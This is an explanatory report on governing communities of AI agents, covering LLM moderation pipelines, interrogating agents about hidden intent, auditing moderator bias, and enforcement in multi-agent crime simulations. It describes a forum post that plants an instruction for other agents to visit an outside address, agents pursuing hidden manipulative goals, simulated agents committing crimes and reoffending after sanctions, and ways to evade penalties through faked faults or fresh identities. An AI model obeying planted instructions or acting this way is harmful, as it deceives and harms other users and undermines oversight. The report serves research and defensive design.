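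Several institutions would have a role in the dealer's expulsion. A legislature would pass the rule on unowned equipment within limits set by a constitution. Another institution would define who can be a member and check identities. An enforcement body would apply penalties in steps, beginning with a warning, and a judicial body would hear the dealer's appeal and record its interpretation of the rule for later cases. Other institutions would fund this work and monitor whether agents' behaviour was drifting from human values.

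Nobody has tested whether a community built this way governs agents better. Ruan has used the design only as a checklist for assessing the software and services around OpenClaw. Its 64 yes-or-no items cover whether each institution has infrastructure, working procedures, coordination with other institutions and a basis in stated values. Ruan found 12 of them present, or 19%. Stricter scoring gave 17%, and more generous scoring gave 30%.

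Nine of the 12 items were infrastructure and three were working procedures. Ruan found no formal coordination between institutions and no basis in stated values. Enforcement scored two out of four and the judicial function scored zero, which Ruan compares to a city with "police but no courts". Two trained researchers scored the items separately and agreed closely, which shows that people can apply the checklist consistently, but not that a community needs all 16 institutions. Ruan calls the design a heuristic rather than a falsifiable claim.

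Ruan warns that membership rules and enforcement without courts could leave expelled agents with no recourse, yet the roadmap for building these institutions puts enforcement in its first stage and courts in its third. The dealer could lose its account long before anyone could hear its appeal. A small forum would do better to introduce enforcement and courts together, even if the court is only one person with the power to reverse an expulsion.

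Dividing powers also achieves little if one host controls every institution, or if the same model runs them all, as one model ran both Seymour Cash and Claudius in Anthropic's shop. A judicial agent that is a copy of the administrator may repeat its mistake and uphold the expulsion. Someone also has to write the constitution before there is a legislature to approve it. Ruan acknowledges this circularity and suggests partial remedies, such as letting those affected help define the values and giving early rules an expiry date.

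## How a governing agent detects and judges violations

A governing agent that has the right to enforce the rules still has to work out which posts break them. On a busy site it does this thousands of times a day, mostly without a person checking, so even a low error rate can produce many wrong decisions.

### One post through the pipeline

Suppose an assistant on the camera forum lists a used lens. The listing gives a price and describes the condition, then tells buyers' agents to fetch an inspection report from an outside address before they reply. A typical moderation pipeline would handle it as follows:

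1. The site's software records the text, the account and the time, and checks fixed limits such as posts per hour.
2. A content filter, usually a small and cheap classifier, looks for obvious spam, threats and abuse. It finds none here.
3. A language model reads the post alongside the forum's rules, the thread and perhaps the account's history, and judges whether the post breaks a rule.
4. The governing agent leaves the post up, removes it or holds it for a person to check.
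5. The software logs the decision, the rule and the reason. EU law requires many platforms to send the author a statement of reasons as well.

The third step depends on how the host presents the rules. Older classifiers learned them from labelled examples, so changing the policy often meant collecting new examples. A language model can read the policy in its prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, whose policy runs to about 3,000 words. Models that saw only a short definition of each offence flagged too many posts. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised the models' F1 score by up to 25%. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught.

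Past decisions can replace written rules. In the Bluesky test, the best models did about as well with examples as with the full policy, but the examples made them slower and more expensive to run. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a cheaper method in which each sufficiently similar past case counts as a vote, and the host changes the policy by relabelling cases.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. The open model Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts a minute when given the full written policy, so one copy could judge 43,000 posts in about 15 hours.

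The logged reason for a decision is harder to rely on. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each model cited only about half of the 177 rules. The models also tended to cite different rules when they disagreed about a post, and two human reviewers often could not agree on which model had decided better. So some of what an audit counts as error is reasonable disagreement about what the policy means. The log should at least record the versions of the rules and the model used for the decision, since either may have changed by the time an owner complains.

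### When the author is an agent

The lens listing passed the content filter because it contains nothing that would offend or threaten a person. But another agent may treat the listing's last sentence as an instruction and visit the address. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Moderation by Interrogation* that harmless-looking posts can lead agents to reveal sensitive information or run up costs for their owners.

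The administrator also cannot see what the owner told the seller's assistant to do. The owner may have asked it to sell a lens or to get as many agents as possible to visit the address, and the listing could look the same either way. Filters may have trouble with the writing too, since *HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech detectors performed worse on text from newer language models, which have a wider vocabulary.

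An agent is easier to moderate than a person in one respect. A human seller might take a day to answer a moderator's question, or ignore it, but an AI assistant can answer several before its listing appears.

### Judging intent by questioning

Al-Lawati and colleagues built a moderation system called Bot-Mod around this advantage. It examines posts that have passed a content filter and estimates which of five intents lies behind each one. The only benign intent is genuine participation. The others are disguised promotion, spam, pushing a political or ideological agenda, and getting other agents to reveal information or take actions.

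Bot-Mod first assigns a probability to each intent based on the post alone. It then asks the agent up to three questions drawn from research on investigative interviews. One is an unexpected question about how the agent made the post, another is a request for details that the moderator can check, and the third is a claim about the agent's purpose for the agent to correct if it is wrong.

The system does not ask a model whether the answers sound innocent. It has the moderator's model play an agent with each of the five intents in turn, and measures how predictable the real answer is in each role. The probability of intent *t* then changes as follows:

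new *P*(*t*) ∝ old *P*(*t*) × exp(β × (ℓ(*t*) − μ(*t*)))

Here ℓ(*t*) is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer when the model plays that role. Subtracting μ(*t*), the average for typical answers to the same kind of question, corrects for roles that make every answer look likely. The weight β, which the researchers fitted to training data, is 15.4. After each update, the system rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

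Suppose the lens listing has only two possible intents, genuine participation (80% likely) and disguised promotion (20% likely). The assistant's first answer scores 0.1 above typical in the promotion role and exactly typical in the participation role. This multiplies the odds of promotion by exp(1.54), or about 4.7, and raises its probability to 54%. Two more such answers would raise it to 84% and then 96%. Bot-Mod stops early if it is 98% sure either way, and otherwise decides after the third answer. It flags the agent if the combined probability of the malicious intents is at least 50%.

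The researchers tested Bot-Mod on MOLT-INTENT, a dataset they based on Moltbook. A language model wrote instructions for agents with known intents, and three small open models followed those instructions to write the posts and comments. About 1,900 test items came from communities that the researchers had also used to tune the system, and about 2,200 came from communities new to it. The score below combines catching malicious agents with naming the right intent, and each pair of figures gives familiar communities first:

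| Method | Combined score | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 / 0.684 | 9.1% / 7.0% |
| Model judge reading answers to the same questions | 0.655 / 0.661 | 14.0% / 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod before any questions | 0.610 / 0.604 | 6.6% / 12.2% |
| One prompt about the post alone | 0.601 / 0.600 | 5.5% / 9.2% |
| Classifier trained on the dataset | 0.591 / 0.519 | 9.6% / 8.9% |
| AgentXposed, an earlier questioning system | 0.500 / 0.492 | 23.9% / 25.4% |

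Bot-Mod caught 67.2% of malicious items in familiar communities and 58.2% in new ones. Questioning helped most with comments, which are short and reveal little, but comments also produced most of the false positives. In familiar communities, Bot-Mod flagged 14.6% of benign comments and 3.6% of benign posts. In new communities, the judge that read the answers in the ordinary way caught 69.9% of malicious items, more than Bot-Mod, but it flagged more than twice as many benign ones.

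These results come from small models given invented instructions, so they are only a rough guide to a site full of frontier agents. Bot-Mod also recognises only the intents on its list and does not cover agents that do harm by accident while following benign instructions. Each item took about 18 calls to the moderator's model, and owners would presumably pay for their agents' answers.

Judging intent also makes a removal harder to justify. If the administrator took down the lens listing on this basis, the log would record an estimated 96% probability that the assistant had a hidden purpose, but the listing might not break any published rule. The forum would need a rule against hidden purposes and a way for owners to respond to the accusation, for example by showing the instructions they gave.

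### Why most removals can be wrong

More than 40% of Bot-Mod's test data was malicious. Violations are much rarer on most sites, so at the same error rates, a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

Suppose a site receives 43,000 posts a day, somewhat more than Moltbook averaged in early 2026. If 2% break the rules, there are 860 violations and 42,140 permitted posts. A moderator that removes 95% of the violations and 3% of the permitted posts takes down 817 posts correctly and 1,264 by mistake. Only 39% of its removals are right, even though it judges about 97% of all posts correctly.

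Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most:

| Change | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 817 | 1,264 | 39% |
| Moderator catches every violation | 860 | 1,264 | 40% |
| Moderator flags 1% of permitted posts | 817 | 421 | 66% |
| 20% of posts break the rules | 8,170 | 1,032 | 89% |

Catching more violations barely raises the share of flags that are correct, and flagging fewer permitted posts raises it a lot. The violation rate in the last row is close to the share of harmful posts that Jiang and colleagues found on Moltbook, so the same moderator's flags could be correct much more often there than on a forum with few violations. If Bot-Mod performed as it did in familiar communities, only about 13% of its flags would be correct at a 2% violation rate.

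The assumed rates are fairly realistic, except that catching 95% of violations is generous. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe. Between 31% and 55% of the flags from four leading models were correct, which implies that the models wrongly flagged roughly 1.5% to 3.6% of permitted posts. They caught only 58% to 67% of the unsafe ones. Bluesky's own system made no wrong flags in this sample but caught just 12% of the unsafe posts. All these figures are rough because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts.

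A second reviewer could correct most of the wrong removals if its errors were independent of the first reviewer's. With the same error rates, a second reviewer checking all 2,081 removals would then confirm 776 correct ones and 38 wrong ones, so about 95% of the confirmed removals would be right. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four models on a standard hate-speech detection test and found that all four failed on the same item 9.5 times as often as independent errors would predict.

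### What audits of model moderators found

Moderators with similar overall accuracy can make opposite kinds of errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested ten open models and three reference models on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. The more recent gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% and missed 19%.

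Most of these models are small and old, and many of the harmless items were included to provoke false alarms, so the rates don't reliably predict error rates on a current forum. A host still has to weigh false alarms against misses. Hu calculated that OLMo-2-7B would be the best choice where at most 5% of content is harmful and both errors are equally bad, because its low rate of false alarms would make up for its high rate of misses.

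Models built for moderation were not clearly better than general-purpose models. In Hu's test, four moderation models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. On random Bluesky posts, a later version of Llama Guard did worse than the general-purpose model it was based on, even when it had Bluesky's full policy.

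Hu also reworded the instructions for four models on three of the datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model still leaned towards the same kind of error. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the lean in four of them, so a host could change its moderator's behaviour without changing any rules.

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested how language affects general judging by asking four models which of two answers better followed an instruction, using 419 pairs in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Moving from English to another version changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts, and every model was most accurate in English. When the two answers were translations of each other, the models usually called it a tie, so they did not simply favour English text. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across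 Global Languages* (2026) found a similar problem in safety evaluation, where model and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages.

The gaps can be much larger in a deployed product. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) audited Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, which blocks some questions about elections. The safeguard worked for 93% of English prompts about the EU elections and 23% of Greek ones.

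In September 2026, Wang and Song tested how well four models detect hateful sentences, using 421 sentence templates and changing only the group each one mentioned. All four models scored above 95% on accuracy averaged over hateful and non-hateful items. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about six other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The other two models showed little or no gap.

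The stated reasons helped explain the gap. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it described the hostility as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but recognised an attack on a protected group in another version of the same sentence. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap, and it made one model overlook more attacks on immigrants, a group the definition left out.

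Reclaimed slurs cause the opposite error. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave eight systems 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with those labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black communities, and one system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. Most of the systems were old, and WildGuard's designers meant it for chatbot conversations rather than social media.

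Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This improved some systems' decisions and worsened others', but the models that gave reasons used the new terms whatever they decided. A host that updates its policy and then reads only the logged reasons could easily overestimate how much its moderator's decisions have changed.

### Judges that favour their own model family

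The moderator may also treat members differently depending on which models they run on. This is hard to measure because a judge may rate answers from its own model family higher simply because they are better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. A judge from each of four model families compared pairs of answers from all four families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No model judged its own answers. Qwen answers won 62% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the other three judges. Yi answers were weaker overall, but they also did better with their own family's judge, winning 50% of the support compared with 42% from the others. Across the four families, the average advantage from a same-family judge was 6.7 percentage points, ranging from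 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Familiarity probably explains much of this. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to it, and accounting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Adding human ratings of the answers did not reduce it.

The order of the answers mattered even more than the model family. Swapping the same two answers changed the judge's choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. The models were old, and family bias doesn't appear in every model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but it found no family bias in Llama or Mistral models.

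These studies tested how models compare two answers, not how they decide whether a post broke a rule, so the bias may be smaller in ordinary moderation. It seems most likely to matter when the administrator chooses between two conflicting versions of events. If a buyer's assistant and a seller's assistant disagree about a damaged lens, the one that shares a model family with the administrator could have an unfair advantage. The host can reduce this risk by using judges from several model families and showing them the two versions in both orders.

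### How to audit a governing agent

An auditor can find wrong removals by having people read a random sample of what the moderator removed. In the example with 43,000 posts, about 61 of every 100 removals would be mistakes. Missed violations are much harder to find by sampling, because there are only 43 among the almost 41,000 posts the moderator left up, so a reviewer would have to read about 950 posts to find one.

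An auditor can measure the moderator's error rates by writing test posts whose correct treatment is already known, mixing them with ordinary traffic and counting the errors. Measuring a 95% catch rate to within three percentage points would take about 200 violating posts, and measuring a 3% false-positive rate to within one point would take about 1,100 permitted posts. The host can send the test posts through the pipeline without showing them to members. If the moderator questions authors, as Bot-Mod does, each test post also needs an agent that can answer as its author.

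**Paired posts.** Bias needs a different test, in which two posts differ in only one feature. Wang and Song changed the group a sentence mentioned, but an auditor of the camera forum could change the language, the age of the account or the model that wrote the listing. Suppose the auditor submits 500 pairs from old and new accounts, and the moderator treats the two posts differently in 40 of them. If the new account does worse in 30 of those 40, chance is an unlikely explanation, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in about one in 450 such audits. Submitting some identical pairs as well would show how often the moderator treats identical posts differently.

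Outsiders can run this test without the host's help. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services by sending them text and recording the results, and an owner with two accounts could do something similar on a forum. If the forum uses shadow bans, the owner would need another account to check whether each post is visible. The results go out of date when the host changes the model or the prompt, so the auditor should keep the test posts and repeat the audit.

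**Runs with and without moderation.** Neither test shows how moderation affects the community as a whole. Zerhoudi and colleagues could only compare Moltbook before and after each rule change, when other things were changing too. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) avoids this problem with COSMOS, a simulator that runs the same conversation twice, once with moderation and once without. Its agents stand in for human users, with personalities and backgrounds drawn from real data. The same input always produces the same output, so any difference between the two runs comes from the moderation and its knock-on effects.

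Banning agents after their second toxic post cut total toxicity by about half, but it also removed 45% of all content. Much of that content was harmless, and the bans separated toxic posts from healthy ones only slightly better than chance. Banning agents after their ninth toxic post removed 4% of content and reduced toxicity by only about 6%. Warnings tailored to the offender reduced toxicity by 8% to 11% in four of the five runs without removing any content, but had no effect in the fifth.

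These figures come from a small, uncensored model, and about 7% of what it wrote was not believable as social media content. An auditor of an agent community would need to run the simulation with the models and instructions that owners choose.

COSMOS also uses one classifier both to decide which posts to punish and to measure how toxic the conversation is. If the classifier wrongly rates a harmless post as toxic, the simulator counts removing that post as an improvement. To use this method on a real governing agent, an auditor would need people, or at least a different model, to label a sample of posts from both runs.

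## How rules are enforced, and what happens when the host cheats

Once a community can recognise violations, it can enforce a rule in two ways. *Prevention* blocks an action before it takes effect. *Deterrence* penalises the action afterwards, so that violators lose more than they gain. On the camera forum, the software could reject any listing without a serial number, or the administrator could fine sellers who omit it.

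Prevention depends very little on the agent, because a rejected listing never appears, no matter which model wrote it or what the agent's owner asked for. But the software has to recognise the forbidden action in advance, and whoever runs the check has to be honest.

Deterrence assumes much more. The agent has to know about the penalty, care about what it would lose and be able to change its behaviour. It also has to expect that someone will report the violation and prove it. For an agent that weighs costs and gains, breaking a rule stops paying when

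*r* × *p* × *L* > *G*

where *r* is the chance that someone reports the violation, *p* is the chance that the report is proven, *L* is the loss from the penalty and *G* is the gain from the violation. Research on human crime finds that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. That may not carry over to agents, which may not fear a penalty or even remember it.

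*Guardrails Between Agents*, published in November 2026 by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin, gives the most detailed comparison of the two methods. The researchers have an interest in the result because all three designed the rule system they tested, and two of them designed CoordX, the protocol it runs on. To limit bias, they pre-registered the hypotheses and methods of their four studies before the main runs, reported every run, and published their code and data.

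### Refusing crimes and punishing them

The researchers rebuilt Emergence World, the simulation in which a town of Grok agents died out within four days. Ten agents shared a town, and each took one turn per simulated hour, with 39 software tools available. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers ran every agent on one Grok model because they wanted the hardest case. The 79 main runs each lasted two or three simulated days.

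In the CoordX version of the town, each action is an entry in a shared record, with a digital signature that shows who made it. A published set of rules, called a *type*, determines whether the entry is valid.

Study 1 tested prevention in 21 runs. In the three runs where the type blocked all four crime tools, it stopped 87 attempts and no crimes occurred. Signing actions without blocking any made no clear difference. Towns with signatures alone averaged 8.7 crimes and ordinary towns averaged 12.3, but the ordinary runs ranged from 0 to 33. One protected town still collapsed when its agents ran out of energy.

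Some runs allowed a limited number of each crime. No run exceeded its limits, but in one, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A host that blocks only the most common offence may therefore see more of the others.

Study 2 compared prevention with deterrence. The researchers made crime more rewarding and let victims and witnesses report it at the police station. In one condition, reports relied on witnesses and succeeded about as often as similar crimes lead to legal action in New South Wales, which is 30% of the time for a punch. In another, a report succeeded whenever the signed record contained the crime. The main comparison had five runs per condition:

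| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Deterrence with witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Deterrence with signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor was an agent instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. It committed 90% of the crimes in Study 2 and made 36 of the 37 attempts that the type refused.

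Total crime was higher with deterrence than without it. But this was a poor test, because few victims walked to the police station to report anything. Study 3 let agents report from anywhere, in ten complete runs of two days each. Agents now reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 36 of 39 reports (92%), and the other three matched no crime. Witnesses proved 21 of 50 reports (42%). Towns with the record had 118 crimes in total, compared with 154 in towns that relied on witnesses, and had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs.

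The record may not have caused all of that difference. Agents in those towns also read in their instructions that a reported crime was always proven, while agents in the other towns read only that it might be proven. That statement alone could have discouraged some crimes.

Sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came just before the run ended. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, so agents typically offended again on their next turn.

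However, Anchor received 54 of those 57 sanctions. It had been instructed to cause conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Penalties did not stop this agent, and the three sanctions on other agents are too few to show how an ordinary agent responds.

The other nine agents' crimes are better evidence on that question. In Study 2, they fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 with witnesses and 9 with the record. In Study 3, which had no unenforced towns, there were 28 with witnesses and 11 with the record. Few of these agents received a sanction, so the threat of one may have deterred them. This evidence is only suggestive, because each condition had just five runs and results differed greatly between runs.

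An agent that weighed the expected gain and penalty would still have found crime worthwhile. Intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, and a proven report took away 210. If agents report 33% of crimes, the expected loss is about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, who proved intimidation 48.6% of the time. The expected penalty would have exceeded the gain only if agents had reported more than 38% of crimes with the record, or 78% with witnesses. Reporting was also risky, as offenders in Study 3 committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

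### Whether ordinary agents respond to penalties

Other experiments have used agents whose goal is to earn as much as possible, so penalties can influence what they do. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which five agents could each keep their tokens or contribute to a shared pool. A manager could spend tokens to punish or reward the others. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of turns without a manager or any communication, and in 100% with both.

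Communication without a manager had already raised Grok's rate to 95%, so this result is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. Mixed groups that could always communicate offer a fairer comparison. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, the least cooperative model, and by half a point in the group without it. The manager's powers therefore seem to matter most when some members would otherwise contribute nothing.

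The evidence from other models and settings is mixed. *Institutional AI* (2026) found that enforcement during a simulated market reduced collusion compared with both no governance and a ban written only in the agents' prompts. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models' contributions to a shared pool stayed flat or rose over repeated rounds, whereas people's contributions fall. Teo concluded that the models did not revise their beliefs about the other players during the game. Such models may not learn from penalties either.

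*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight ways of running a market in which 18 agents could take another agent's goods without delivering their own. The researchers added more and more cheats over 200 rounds. The best method prevented cheating by having a neutral mediator carry out both sides of a trade once both agents had agreed to use it. Honest agents earned 1,556 points under mediation, 1,209 with communication alone, 852 with a complaints court, and 685 when agents could pay to punish one another.

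Ng and Shen's explanation for the last two results is incomplete. They argue that fees discouraged agents from complaining or punishing, but an unused court should leave a market roughly as it was. Both methods were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had joined. The honest agents may have been spending points on punishing each other, or the runs may have gone badly by chance, since Ng and Shen ran each method only once.

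These experiments suggest that a penalty works better when it threatens something the agent's instructions tell it to pursue. A host usually cannot see those instructions, so it cannot know in advance which members a fine will deter.

### When the host cheats

Ng and Shen's mediator was part of the simulation's software and had no side to favour, but a real host may have its own agents among the members. Study 4 in *Guardrails Between Agents* tested what happens when such a host abuses its position.

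The researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C had Anchor and three others, while A and B had three each. All agents could see who belonged to which organisation. Crime tools were forbidden, and agents could report any crime that got through. There were five two-day runs in each of four conditions:

- **Honest host.** Organisation C ran the software that refused crimes, held the only log and judged every report honestly.
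- **Cheating host.** Organisation C had the same powers but abused them.
- **Shared record.** There was no host in charge. Each organisation checked every action with its own software.
- **Shared record with cheating.** Organisation C tried the same abuses as the cheating host.

The cheating was a fixed script that the researchers wrote, not something the agents chose. Organisation C skipped the check for its own agents and deleted their crimes from the log, but enforced the rules on A and B as normal. Every four hours, it also had one of its agents falsely accuse a random member of A or B of intimidation.

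| Condition | Crimes by C's agents | Crime attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None made |
| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record | 0 | 88 | None made |
| Shared record with cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Across the studies, the CoordX type refused 341 attempts in the 18 runs where it banned crime completely. An honest host did just as well in Study 4, so the shared record was useful only because a host might cheat. The members could not tell from the host's own log whether the host was honest.

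Under the cheating host, Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 32 against A and B and 39 against its own organisation. Agents filed 42 complaints about the host's side, and the host upheld none. Fifteen came from Organisation C's own agents, so belonging to the host's organisation did not protect them. All 55 false reports led to sanctions against innocent agents.

The victims kept filing complaints and did not retaliate, which the researchers had not expected. Agents from A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. They attempted 5 crimes against C's agents, compared with 6 under the honest host. No agent proposed expelling any of C's agents, though the rules allowed it.

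This passivity is weaker evidence than it appears. The instructions in all four conditions told agents that the system refused crimes and proved reported ones from the record. That was false under the cheating host, so agents that kept reporting were doing what their instructions suggested would work. The agents also had only two days to notice a pattern and organise a vote. Expelling Anchor would have stopped the crimes but not the false accusations, because Organisation C would still have controlled the log and judged the reports.

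Even so, governed agents may not expose a host's abuses, so their owners would need to watch for warning signs, such as complaints against one group always failing.

### What a shared record can check

The shared record stopped the cheating by taking decisions away from the organisation that stood to gain from them. When Anchor tried to intimidate someone, its signed request went to all three organisations, and the action took effect only if both organisations other than Anchor's own accepted it. Organisation C's software approved 79 such requests, and A and B refused all of them.

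The same principle protected the accused. A report against a member of B counted as proven only if both A and C found the signed record of the crime. C claimed to have found it, but A had no such entry, so the report failed.

*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) explains why separate organisations can reach the same verdict without trusting one another. Each record identifies its rules by a digest, a short code computed from their exact text. Changing the text changes the digest, so nobody can secretly rewrite the rules, whereas Moltbook's host could secretly rewrite its instruction files. The rules also always give the same result for the same entries. A verdict depends only on the entry being judged, the entries above it in the record and any it cites, so nothing added later can change it.

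Members could use such rules to control a governing agent. On the camera forum, a ban might be valid only if it cited an earlier warning to the same account. Each owner's software could check for the warning without relying on the administrator's log.

Two assistants might sell the same lens at the same moment, and the record would accept both sales because neither entry can reflect the other. The type can label the sales as conflicting but does not determine which one stands. Because every other organisation must approve an action, one dishonest organisation could also block legitimate actions. Study 4 tested neither this nor two organisations cheating together.

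Study 4 also relied on a simulation engine that carried out the organisations' verdicts. The camera forum's host controls the server, so it could hide a listing that every owner's software had accepted. The shared record would let members prove what the host had done, but it would not restore the listing.

Most importantly, a shared record cannot show whether a permitted message is misleading. It can show that a seller's assistant signed a listing and included a serial number, but not that the lens works. The CoordX agents could still use permitted tools to insult each other, lie or conspire against another agent, and the researchers did not measure these harms. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of signed records for dealings between agents and businesses, also points out that control of a digital identity does not prove authority to act for an organisation. The dealer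 may therefore never have approved a signed sale.

### Warnings, quarantine and bans

A community still needs penalties for violations that software cannot block in advance. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposed a system for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. Penalties rise from a warning through limits on activity and suspended privileges to a ban. Serious violations count for more, so a member who manipulates votes with other agents reaches the harsher penalties faster than one who posts poor content.

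An agent that keeps no memory between sessions may lose its voting rights on Monday and try to vote on Tuesday without knowing about the penalty. Johnson's software would therefore enforce each restriction itself and let agents and their owners look up their status. The penalty can then limit the damage even if the agent learns nothing from it.

Johnson also separates broken agents from dishonest ones. If an agent starts posting duplicates because of a software fault, the system puts it in *quarantine*. The agent's votes then count for less and its contributions go into a low-priority queue, but the agent does not move up the ladder. The owner can also request quarantine. If nobody repairs the agent within a set time, the ordinary penalties apply.

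The system treats random errors as a sign of a fault, and errors that consistently favour bad content as a sign of dishonesty. However, a dishonest agent could add random mistakes to look broken, and an honest agent could have a consistent bias from its training. The time limit on quarantine reduces the problem of faked faults, but an owner accused because of a training bias would need a way to contest the decision.

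At higher penalty levels, the system notifies the owner, who can pause the agent, fix it and bring it back. This would have been the most promising response to Anchor, because an owner can change the instructions that a penalty leaves in place. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues more generally that sanctions are a tool for improving future behaviour and should therefore lead to changes in the AI system.

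Notifying owners rules out shadow bans, and telling other members about penalties may also help. In the game by Seyedin and colleagues, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises when everyone could see who had been punished and why. When punished agents did not know who had punished them or why, and the others saw nothing, GPT-4o broke 2.4% of its promises and Grok broke 4.3%. These differences are small and come from a few runs, and Qwen broke about 21% of its promises in both conditions.

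Nobody has shown that Johnson's ladder works. In simulations with 100 simple programmed agents, no agent broke the rules often enough to receive even the lowest penalty, and removing the penalties changed nothing. Yet Johnson also reports that 3.3% to 6.8% of honest or broken agents wrongly received higher-level penalties. These results are hard to reconcile, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to how often the ladder would punish the wrong agent.

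The closest test of escalating penalties comes from Ng and Shen, who compared eight methods. In one, a regulator issued a warning, then three rising fines, then a three-round suspension, and eased the penalty after two clean rounds. Honest agents earned about 7% more than with communication alone, and no other method shared the gains more equally. This is mildly encouraging, but a 7% difference in a single run could easily be chance.

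### When a new identity is free

A ban closes an account, but its owner may be able to open another within minutes. The economic model by Gatta and colleagues shows how much this weakens the penalty. In their numerical examples, an agent earns a 6% fee on the business it handles and could steal 70% of it. Suppose an assistant on the camera forum handles $10,000 of sales a month on those terms, and its owner values each month's income 5% less than the previous month's.

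Honest trading is worth $600 / 0.05, or $12,000, while stealing brings in $7,000 once, so honesty would pay better if the ban were permanent. But if the owner can open a free account every month and steal again, stealing pays better even if each new account attracts only 4% of the old business. It is then worth $7,000 now and about $5,300 later, or about $12,300 in total.

A deposit can change this calculation. Suppose the assistant must deposit $5,000, which it loses if it steals, and new accounts must deposit the same share of their sales. Stealing then gains only $2,000 the first time. If tying up the money costs 1% a month, honest trading is worth $11,000. Repeated theft would then pay only if each new account kept about 24% of the old business.

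Larger deposits tie up more of honest agents' money. In Gatta and colleagues' model, raising the deposit never made cheating profitable in more situations, as long as the cost of holding the deposit stayed below the agent's fee. Beyond that point, honest trading might no longer be worthwhile. They also found that forcing a cheat to start again with a new account generally deterred cheating more than letting it keep its old account with a worse rating, so bans still have some value when new accounts are free.

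Limiting what new accounts can do also helps, but only partly. Johnson gives newcomers the smallest possible vote, but someone who can create thousands of agents could still outvote established members. He suggests remedies such as limiting how quickly anyone can create identities and adding a registration cost for each owner.

A permanent identifier is not enough, because it may not show who controls the agent. Gatta and colleagues give the example of ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It gives an agent a lasting public identity, but the agent's owner can abandon it and register another. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) asks whether owners under sanction should be allowed to create "new" agents. One arrangement it considers would give agents their creator's reputation, which would make it harder to escape a bad record by copying an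 agent.

### Whether penalties should fall on owners

If a ban works only when it follows the owner, it may seem simpler to penalise the owner directly. The owner chooses the agent's instructions, can replace its model and has money to lose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which an agent's trading partners would restrict their dealings with it in proportion to a proven breach and restore them once the breach was remedied. These restrictions would count against the person or company legally registered behind the agent. According to the paper, nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct. It therefore makes sense not to rely on the agent alone.

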